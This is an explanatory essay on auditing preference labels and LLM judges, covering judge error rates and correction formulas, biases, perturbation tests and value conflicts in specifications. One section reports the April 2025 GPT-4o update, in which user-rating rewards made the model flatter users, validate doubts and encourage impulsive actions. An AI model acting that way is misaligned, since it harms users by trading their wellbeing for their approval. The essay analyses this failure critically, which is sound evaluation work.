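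The same formula suggests that labelling every pair three times is often inefficient. At 16% error, the rate implied by 73% agreement, training with one label per pair needs about 2.2 times as many pairs as it would with perfect labels. Taking the majority of three labels cuts this to about 1.35 times as many pairs, but uses about four times as many labels as a perfect rater would need. If more pairs are easy to get and mistakes are independent, labelling new pairs once takes fewer labels. Repeated labels make more sense in a gold set, where each label has to be right.

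Other work also finds that moderate random noise is tolerable. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's average score on RewardBench, a standard test for such models, fell only from 0.843 to 0.804 when 25% of its training labels were corrupted at random. With entirely random labels, it scored 0.532, close to chance. Changing the training method can help when more labels are wrong. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) adjusts the training formula to account for flipped labels. With 40% of labels flipped in a set of Reddit summaries, this improved win rates by about 8%, as judged by GPT-5.

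These results are reassuring only about errors without a consistent direction. Gao and colleagues found that the rate of noise mattered and the type didn't, but none of the three types they tested made raters favour the same irrelevant feature. Real mistakes often follow a pattern. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets the chance of a flipped label depend on the record, and *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a test that flips labels according to answer length, which creates a preference for shorter answers. The model can learn a consistent error from raters, as it can from a faulty verifier, and more labels from the same raters would reinforce it.

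Contradictory labels can cause a similar problem even when each one is sincere. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format. Stating the intended preference for each pair helped avoid this and also improved labels from language models.

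## Measuring an LLM judge before relying on it

In Google's audit of HH-RLHF, which labels counted as faulty depended on the choice of LLM judge. A developer can find out what mistakes a judge makes before using it, but this requires some human labels and extra runs.

1. Write a rubric that names the fault. "Is this reply good?" leaves the judge to pick its own standard, but "Does this reply contain a false statement about medication?" has an answer.
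2. Build a gold set from the data that the judge will check, with enough faulty records to estimate the false-pass rate. Keep part of it unseen while adjusting the prompt, and take the final figures from that part.
3. Measure the false-pass rate and the false-alarm rate separately.
4. If the judge compares two answers, run every pair in both orders.
5. Run the judge at least three times on the same records, with caching off so that the software can't return a stored verdict.
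6. Damage some sound answers in a known way and see whether the verdicts change. Then make changes that shouldn't matter, such as extra spacing, and see whether the verdicts stay the same.
7. Measure again whenever the judge, the prompt or the data change.

### Judges that accept nearly everything

The third step needs separate figures for valid and invalid items because a judge can be very good on one and terrible on the other. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

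Overall accuracy hides a judge's failure to reject invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A program that accepted everything would have been right 92.5% of the time. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback would be right 91% of the time.

Suppose a developer uses such a judge to filter 10,000 records, of which 2,000 are invalid. The judge accepts 7,680 of the 8,000 valid records and 1,500 of the invalid ones. So 91.8% of the records pass, and about 16% of those are invalid, only slightly less than the 20% before filtering. Someone who took the pass rate as a measure of quality would think that only about 8% of the original records were invalid.

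Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepting only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues also tried a veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges label it invalid. The table applies the measured rates to the same 10,000 records.

| Judge | Invalid records removed | Valid records lost | Invalid share of what remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
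| Accepts 96% of valid, rejects 25% of invalid | 500 | 320 | 16.3% |
| Veto by four of 14 judges | 618 | 360 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 1,070 | 1,296 | 12.2% |

A simple majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Voting couldn't correct the leniency because nearly all the judges shared it.

The rates come from one difficult task and from models released by 2025, so other judges may have different rates. A judge that checks for obvious insults might make far fewer errors. But the result shows that a developer can't assume a judge's two error rates are similar.

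### Recovering the true rate

If a developer knows both error rates, simple algebra gives the true share of valid records. Sensitivity is the share of valid records that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of invalid records that it rejects. Records pass either because they are valid and the judge accepts them, or because they are invalid and the judge misses the fault:

pass rate = sensitivity × valid share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − valid share)

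Solving for the valid share gives

valid share = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. For the lenient judge above, it gives (0.918 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.168 / 0.21, or 80%, the true share of valid records. The developer learns that about 2,000 of the 10,000 records are invalid, but not which ones.

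The denominator is *J*, the same quantity that determines how much a model can learn from a faulty maths verifier. A small *J* magnifies every error in the other figures. If the sensitivity measured on the gold set had been 94% instead of 96%, the estimate would have been 88%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. With a gold set of 100 valid and 100 invalid records, the lenient judge's 80% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Labelling 200 random records by hand, without a judge, would give a margin of about 5.5 points. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would reduce the margin to about 4.3 points, so the correction is worth using only with a fairly good judge.

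Lee and colleagues point out that the formula works even when the gold set has a different share of invalid records from the dataset. A developer can therefore add invalid records to the gold set to measure specificity properly. But the judge must make errors at the same rates on the gold set and the dataset.

That assumption can fail when a different model writes the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to judge answers to biology questions. Its *J* was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison of two models, using error rates measured on one model's answers led to a confident estimate that the worse model was better. The assumption held well enough for Jain and colleagues, who estimated the error rates of all 14 judges together. After calibrating on five models with human labels,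 they estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 points, whereas the worst single judge had been off by 17.6 points.

A dataset whose answers come from several models therefore needs gold records from each. Fine-tuned judges raise the same problem. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether they remain usable as the models they grade change. The judge can change too, since companies sometimes update a hosted model without announcing it. Rerunning the gold set is an easy way to detect such a change.

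### Agreement and rankings across benchmarks

Developers often choose a judge by its published agreement with human labels. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested how informative those figures are. They ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments.

| Benchmark | What the labels record | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
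| MT-Bench | Which answer experts preferred | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is correct | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | Which answer was "chosen" | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

For every judge on MT-Bench, kappa is much lower than raw agreement. Chance agreement can't explain most of the gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to that. MT-Bench has three verdicts: A, B and tie. If all three were equally common, chance agreement would be one-third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, not 0.5. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, whereas kappa seems to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from disagreements about ties. Anyone who quotes an agreement rate should check which records it excludes.

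The benchmark also affects which judge looks best. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, and 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Some of these shifts mean little, because the MT-Bench kappas are so close that a tiny difference can move a judge several places. But Llama's kappa of 0.28 on JudgeBench is low regardless of rank. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro placed in the top three on all three benchmarks. A judge that predicts people's preferences well may be poor at spotting wrong answers, so the gold set has to test the property the developer wants to check.

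### Position, length and family

Position bias is a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Across both orders, it picked one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would pick each position 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly repeatable and picked one position about 62% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias.

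Counting how often each position wins can miss a judge's sensitivity to order. Minimax M2.7 picked the two positions almost equally often, but swapping the answers still changed 18% of its verdicts. The changes went in both directions and cancelled out in the average. It was the least repeatable judge in the group, so some of those verdicts would probably have changed without a swap. A developer can treat a pair as undecided when the two orders give different results.

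These tests ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changes 8% of its verdicts at temperature 1. Developers therefore have to measure repeatability at the temperature they will use.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. It used to be a serious problem, but Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict for any of the 21 judges they tested (at most about 0.01). They used only one rubric, so another prompt could still produce the bias.

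Correcting for length can make a judge less accurate where longer answers really are better. In SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, length correlated with the human score at 0.79, and removing the effect of length from a judge's verdicts made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. On Nectar, which has seven ranked answers per prompt, the method found 52% of the top two answers with the same correction, down from 58% without it. A fairer test for length bias is to add words to an answer without adding content and check whether its score rises.

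Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls it self-enhancement bias. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't expose it, because the judge can pick its own answer in both positions. Using a different model as the judge isn't enough to rule out similar bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how far judges favour "student" models trained on data from a model related to the judge.

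| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average bias score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One is a further-trained version of the other | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The student had learned enough of the data writer's habits for a related judge to prefer its answers. This matters for synthetic data, which developers often generate and review with the same model. The experiments scored the students' answers, not the training records, so the percentages don't measure how many bad records such a reviewer would miss. They are still a good reason to use a judge from another family, or at least to compare the judge's error rates on answers from related and unrelated models.

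Using judges from different companies also helps find unclear records. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four such judges read 300 conversations and decided which side, if any, the AI had taken. Any two judges disagreed on 10–22% of the conversations, mostly where the AI's position was ambiguous.

### Testing with damaged answers

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the research organisation RAND that tests a judge on altered answers. A language model rewrites an answer so that it breaks the rubric but keeps the same topic and structure, and a good judge should reverse its verdict. Other rewrites change only the layout, wording or length, so the verdict should stay the same. The software also sends the judge identical copies of an answer to test whether it gives the same verdict each time. A person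 can edit or reject any rewrite before the test.

Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. On FORTRESS, which tests whether models assist with threats to public safety, the judges gave the right verdict on an average of 50% of the answers rewritten to reverse the correct label. On HarmBench, a similar test, they averaged 63% on such answers. The judges did worst on student essays, which they had to score from 1 to 6 rather than pass or fail.

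Layout also seemed to affect the judges' scores. On HarmBench, the judges scored 68% on identical copies but 50–62% on copies with different line breaks, spacing or indentation. The scores measure agreement with the expected label, so a judge that misgraded the original could be marked wrong again on the reformatted copy even if the layout had no effect. The drop from 68% is therefore more informative than the 50–62% alone.

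Each test used only about 10 to 16 items. If a judge gets five out of ten verdicts right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The results are too imprecise to rank the judges, but they are good evidence that the tests find problems worth measuring with a larger sample.

The damaged answers need checking too. For AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful requests, a reviewer had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts that software was meant to make worse. On the finished set, Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 damaged transcripts and wrongly failed one of 16 good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two and wrongly failed four. The choice between them depends on whether a developer cares more about keeping faults out or keeping good records.

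### Hard tasks without a reference answer

A reference answer can make judging much easier, but most judges in data pipelines work without one. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared judging with and without a reference answer on plans for using software tools. A plan has to choose the right tools, give each one the right inputs, put the steps in order and cover the whole request. The benchmark has 3,808 records with known correct plans. Five models wrote plans, a program scored them against the correct ones, and six judges scored them on the same four criteria.

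A judge scored each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and its alignment was 1 minus the distance between its score and the program's. Alignment fell as the requests became vaguer, about 1.5 times faster without the correct plan than with it. Verma and colleagues report that without the correct plan, all six judges, from a 20-billion-parameter model to the most advanced ones, converged on 77–82% alignment on the hardest requests. They call this a ceiling that a more capable judge can't overcome.

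The figure of about 80% measures how close the judges' scores were to the program's, not the share of verdicts that were right. It depended far more on which model wrote the plans than on which judge scored them. It ranged from about 69% for plans by the weakest model to 85% for plans by the strongest, while every judge's average over the five models fell between 78% and 80%.

The prompt may explain part of this pattern. Verma and colleagues instructed judges to start from full marks when they had no correct plan to compare with. Judges that gave every plan full marks would all have the same alignment, equal to the plans' average score. When the researchers changed the starting point to half marks, average alignment rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models' plans, but by no more than one point for the others. So the prompt accounts for part of the ceiling, though mostly for weak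 plans.

Two other common remedies did little. Asking one judge to reason before answering changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points, and a panel of all six judges did no better than the best single judge. Having one judge score each criterion separately, instead of giving a free-form assessment, raised its alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points when it had the correct plan. With another judge and another model's plans, the gain was smaller, and alignment fell slightly on hard requests.

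Even the correct plan sometimes lowered a judge's average alignment, by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues think these judges relied too heavily on the reference and penalised harmless differences from it. But in a follow-up test on medium and hard requests, Gemini did as well with a correct plan for an unrelated task as with the right one. A judge that was following the reference should have done much worse. It seems more likely that having any reference made Gemini stricter. A developer who adds reference answers to a prompt should therefore measure the judge again.

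### Where judges match or beat human annotators

Judges do well when the task is to mark an answer against a reliable reference. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators and 54 language models marked 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.80. By the paper's criteria, 23 models were about as consistent with the annotators as the annotators were with one another, and another four were more consistent. Several of these models were fairly small and open, so this kind of marking doesn't need the most expensive judge.

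The best models can also recognise correct answers without that help. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels on about 96% of items.

LLM judges can also do well on matters of taste. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that well-prompted judges reach or exceed the agreement between human annotators on subjective tasks. In one of the studies it cites, GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus on chatbot answers more often than individual raters did. An individual's labels reflect personal tastes and mistakes, so a judge that has learned the average preference can predict the consensus better than most people can. Such a judge is useful for finding careless labels, though the consensus it predicts may still be wrong.

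In practice, the most relevant comparison is between an LLM judge and the people a developer would otherwise hire. Language models have, for instance, agreed with expert coders more than crowd workers did. Dev and colleagues report that, in recent studies, a simple rubric-based judge worked as well as more complicated ones and was orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than non-expert human graders.

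A judge's success at one task is weak evidence that it will do well at another. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa with human annotators in the reference-marking test, at 0.81. On JudgeBench, where it had to work out for itself which answer was correct, it came last of the 21 judges, with a kappa of 0.27.

### How many human labels a judge can save

To estimate what share of a model's answers are sound, someone can label a random sample by hand, then add a judge's verdicts on many more answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are, adding them can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This limit holds even with unlimited verdicts and the best way of combining them with the human labels.

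A standard way to combine the two starts with the judge's pass rate on all the answers. It then adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the hand-labelled sample, which removes the judge's bias. The best version also adjusts how much weight the judge gets. The benefit depends on the correlation *ρ* between human and judge verdicts. At best, each human label does the work of

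1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no better than the model, so the most a label can do is the work of two.

This is because such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are unsound answers. Suppose 90% of the answers are sound, and the judge flags every unsound answer along with an equal number of sound ones. It is right 90% of the time, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels give as precise an estimate as 180 would without the judge. The lenient judge from the filtering example agrees with the true labels on 82% of the records, but its ρ² is only 0.09, so 100 human labels are equivalent to only about 110.

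The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Each answer is either sound or unsound, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict.
- The people label a random sample.
- The estimate has to be unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.
- The method uses only the verdicts and doesn't try to predict from the prompts where the judge will fail.
- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are sound.

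Relaxing some of these assumptions changes little. If the judge gives a probability instead of a yes or no, a similar limit applies to the standard method. Dividing the data into groups and sampling each one separately can help, but in experiments the judge rarely did more than double the value of the labels. With yes-or-no verdicts on a multiple-choice test, it more than doubled their value only when the strongest models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

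The last assumption is the easiest to avoid, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for the standard method rises from two to four. A judge may do far better than that if it has a good reference answer or is looking for a simple fault in a weak model's work.

The theorem also applies only to estimating an average. A developer who uses a judge to flag suspicious records for human review isn't drawing a random sample, so the limit doesn't apply. If a judge flags 500 of 10,000 records, including most of the faulty ones, it could save a reviewer far more than half the reading.

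## Finding value judgements and deciding who settles them

A gold set can measure a judge only after someone has decided which labels count as right. For some preference pairs, the facts don't determine which label is right.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her 84-year-old mother into a care home. Her mother lives alone, has fallen twice since autumn and wants to stay where she is. Answer A recommends grab rails, a fall alarm and daily visits, and points out that people who leave home unwillingly often become distressed. Answer B recommends the move, because someone who has fallen twice may well fall again and lie on the floor for hours, and a care home has staff on duty at night. Every factual claim in both answers is true, but they differ on whether the mother's independence or her safety should come first.

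Checking this pair involves three separate tasks:

- detecting that the label depends on how much independence matters compared with safety
- predicting how a particular group, such as people over 80, would choose
- deciding whose choice the model should learn

Software can help find value judgements and predict what some groups would prefer. But even if it predicted correctly that 70% of daughters would prefer answer B, a developer would still have to work out whether daughters should decide.

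### Detecting a value judgement

Disagreement between raters is a poor way to find value judgements, because it can also come from mistakes or from raters without stable preferences. A more direct method is to compare each pair of answers with a list of principles. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which of two answers, if either, better fitted each of 21 principles, using a separate query for each principle. When two principles favour different answers, the pair is in conflict, and someone has to decide which principle matters more. When at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, there is a consensus. When no principle favours either answer, the list offers no guidance.

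A principle about respecting people's choices would favour answer A and one about preventing harm would favour answer B, so this method would flag the care question. It found conflicts in 15–20% of the test pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. That figure depends on the list of principles. If the list had nothing about independence, the method would find a consensus for safety on the care question.

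The method also shows how conflicts between principles were resolved in a dataset. The HH-RLHF labels agreed most often with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and least often with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. A developer can check whether that ranking is the intended one.

Human labels went against GPT-4o's consensus on the principles 28.9% of the time on HH-RLHF and 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, but GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the principles. On HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the same consensus 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. GPT-4o almost never did, but it was mostly being compared with its own judgments.

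Even a correct audit of the labels doesn't show what a model will learn from them. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF ordered 14–21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human labels. The chat models then trained with those reward models ordered 44–71% of the pairs differently, and a random order would differ on about 50%.

Running a small classifier over a whole dataset takes less compute than asking a large model 21 questions per pair. For *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers sorted 6,501 HH-RLHF texts into seven categories of value and used them to train such a classifier. It was about 80% accurate in testing, and people who checked 500 of its outputs found 84% correct. Information seeking was the most common value in the hand-sorted texts, at 37%, and justice and rights the least common, at 3%. Missing every justice and rights text would lower a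 classifier's accuracy by only three points, so overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well it detects rare values.

The classifier also assigns one value to each text, so it can't represent a conflict between two values. It accepts at most 128 tokens, and the two texts in an HH-RLHF pair usually differ only in the last reply. If the software cuts off the end of the text, as is common, the classifier will get identical input for both answers in a long conversation.

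A value is easier to detect when someone has named it in advance. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a judge built on GPT-4o to pick which of two answers better reflected a stated value, such as traditional or secular views. The judge was right 80–91% of the time across five languages. Researchers had selected those answers to represent opposing values, so ordinary pairs would probably be harder.

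### The trade-off in the UltraFeedback labels

If a dataset keeps separate ratings, simple arithmetic can detect some trade-offs. UltraFeedback has four ratings per answer, and *MAPES* (2026) assigns each UltraFeedback pair to the value on which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by the most. After filtering, this gives 14,169 pairs for helpfulness, 11,393 for honesty, 6,352 for instruction following and 5,749 for truthfulness. Ties go to helpfulness first, which inflates its count. A similar program could flag every pair in which the chosen answer scores higher on one rating but lower on another.

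Suppose one answer gets 5 for helpfulness and 3 for truthfulness, and another gets 3 and 5. The ratings alone don't determine which answer is better. Turning the ratings into "chosen" and "rejected" labels requires weights, and taking a plain average means choosing equal weights.

This arithmetic can't reveal a trade-off with a value that nobody rated, such as safety. *Helpful or Safe?* looked for such a trade-off by rescoring 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with two general-purpose reward models and the safety-only component of one of them.

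| Scorer | Agreement with the UltraFeedback labels |
| --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, general score | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, general score | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B, safety score | 45.2% |

Skywork-Reward-V2-8B was not trained on UltraFeedback, so it can't have memorised the labels. The safety scorer disagreed with the labels slightly more often than it agreed. If the labels measured a quality that every reasonable standard shares, it should have agreed more often than not. The result fits labels that favour helpfulness over safety when the two conflict.

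Another explanation is that the safety scorer may work badly on UltraFeedback because it was trained on a different dataset, BeaverTails. When two answers explain how to sort a list in Python, neither is safer, so a safety scorer has to rank them by something irrelevant. If most of the 500 pairs were like this, agreement would be close to 50% whatever the labels favoured. The scorer agreed with the labels on 226 pairs, compared with 250 expected by chance. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in thirty (p = 0.033), and a slight bias towards shorter answers could also cause it.

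So the labels must encode some trade-off because of how people made them, but the evidence that they favour helpfulness over safety is weak. A better test would use only pairs in which safety is clearly at stake, use more than one safety scorer, and leave out labels affected by the score bug.

### Predicting how a group would judge

Language models can be good at estimating a group's average opinion. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

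One person's label is a very noisy measure of a group's opinion. If 30% of a group would call a comment toxic, a single label is either 0 or 1, and its mean squared error as an estimate of that share is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Averaging *k* people's labels reduces the error to 0.21/*k*. A model whose estimate is off by 20 percentage points has a squared error of 0.04, about the same as the average of five people's labels. Asking the same model again hardly helps because it repeats its mistake, but averaging 50 people's labels would reduce the error to about 0.004.

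Amin and colleagues also found that letting a model reason before answering could make its estimates worse. The model tended to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people think. The researchers expect human judgement to remain necessary for small or very specific groups, and wherever people's participation matters in itself.

Telling a judge to answer as a member of a group works much less well. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared ratings from 23 open models with human ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. Without a demographic profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Giving models trained to follow instructions the profile of a Black rater made them match Black raters less closely, especially on offensiveness.

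The profiles seem to have triggered stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but a Black rater's profile raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but a woman's profile raised the models' scores by 0.039. Each text had only about six ratings, so the figures for any one group and text are rough, but the pattern holds over thousands of texts.

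The two papers used different models, groups and measures, so they don't prove that the wording of the question explains the difference. Still, a developer would do better to ask a model what share of people over 80 would prefer answer A than to tell it to answer as an 84-year-old. The developer should also check the model's estimates against real answers from that group.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to run that check. The software repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much agreement falls. With the default settings, the model passes if there is good evidence that disagreement rises by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each.

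Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass their test on pooled raters while matching a smaller group of them poorly. If the model should match every group, they suggest running the test separately for each one. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found no significant difference in error between groups on two datasets, but on a third the error rate was 38% for Black raters and 23–30% for other ethnic groups. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that models consistently matched young men from sub-Saharan Africa least well on three of its four content moderation datasets.

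### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can like a change that is bad for them, so even an accurate prediction of their approval may be a poor basis for a decision. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

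OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This could happen even if every rating was accurate. Someone who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up had probably enjoyed it, but training gave that enjoyment too much weight.

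Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation in the launch process measured it.

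OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to act on good metrics or a few people's unease. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking launches when qualitative signals indicate behaviour problems, even if user trials look good.

This is OpenAI's own account, and the company is tentative about the causes. The account also doesn't show that expert testers are usually right, because OpenAI doesn't report how often they had doubts about updates that turned out well. But a larger trial wouldn't have settled the disagreement, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the model, and the disagreement was about how much that should count.

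### Whether written rules can settle it

One response is to write the decision into a specification. Suppose it says that a model should respect a competent adult's choice unless the adult's life is in serious danger. The label for the care question then no longer depends on each rater's values. A person or an LLM judge only has to check whether an answer follows the rule, and anyone who dislikes the result can challenge that one rule instead of thousands of labels.

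But do two falls amount to serious danger? *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that many rules have a clear core and vague edges, and that the disputes that reach court tend to be about the edges.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such cases by having language models write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, then collecting answers from 12 leading models. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Three LLM judges also checked 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models against OpenAI's full Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or unclear, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Agreement among the judges was only 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more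 than two raters.

Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge built on o3 passed the answer because everything in it was accurate, while Claude failed it because leaving out two established theories made it unreliable. In another case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini supported the refusal under a rule about the user's best interests, while Claude judged that it broke a rule that lets users transform their own material.

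Some rules conflicted. If a request could be meant for research or for harm, answering could break a safety rule, and refusing could break the rule to assume good intentions. Even when all the answers complied with the specification, it didn't always make clear which was best. For example, every model refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways for the user to stay safe.

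Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that whether a judge passes a response can depend on how it interprets a rule. They designed the requests to provoke conflicts, so the results don't show how often a specification fails on ordinary records.

The verdict can also depend on how many rules the judge is given at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judges a simplified set of 57 rules from the Model Spec. In one scenario, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the model replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules. Judging the rules together contradicted the rule-by-rule verdicts in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules, and in 40–80%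 with all 57.

Some of that increase comes from accumulated false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of sound answers on each rule, 57 separate checks will flag 44% of sound answers at least once (1 − 0.99^57). But the judges also became more lenient on individual rules, including rules about staying within an agreed scope and preventing imminent harm. Without a reference answer, we can't tell which verdicts were right. A judge that sees only the rule "Be creative" may find fault too easily. Asking the judges to go through every rule made three of them more consistent and two less consistent.

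Developers can look for unclear rules before using them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has a set of "reasonable interpreters" apply the rules to a scenario and measures how much their verdicts differ. Developers can then reduce the disagreement by rewriting the rules or by restricting how interpreters may read them. Someone still has to decide which interpreters count as reasonable and which reading the new wording should favour.

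Rules that help raters agree can also make their labels less meaningful. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how researchers wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. Their raters agreed well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Written rules therefore still require human judgement, but people apply it to the rules instead of to each record, which saves a lot of work. They can decide once whether two falls count as serious danger, add the case to the specification as an example, and let a judge apply it to similar records. They then need to read the cases on which judges disagree, because those show where the rules are still unclear.

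### Whose preferences the data record

People can settle a disagreement fairly only if the data contain it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that reflected different values. Their choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same questions in English, their answers almost always favoured secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

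This limits what preference labels can record, since developers usually get the answers in a pair from such models. If both answers about the mother had favoured independence, no rater could have expressed a preference for safety. When four answers were sampled in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values in only 15% of cases. Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

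The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 sets of answers, so the dataset shows splits such as six to four. Of the labels, 44% include a written reason, which can show whether someone who chose answer B cared more about safety or had missed the line about the fall alarm. PKU-SafeRLHF preserves a different kind of disagreement by recording separately which answer is more helpful and which is safer, so a developer can decide later how to weight helpfulness and safety, and can change those weights.

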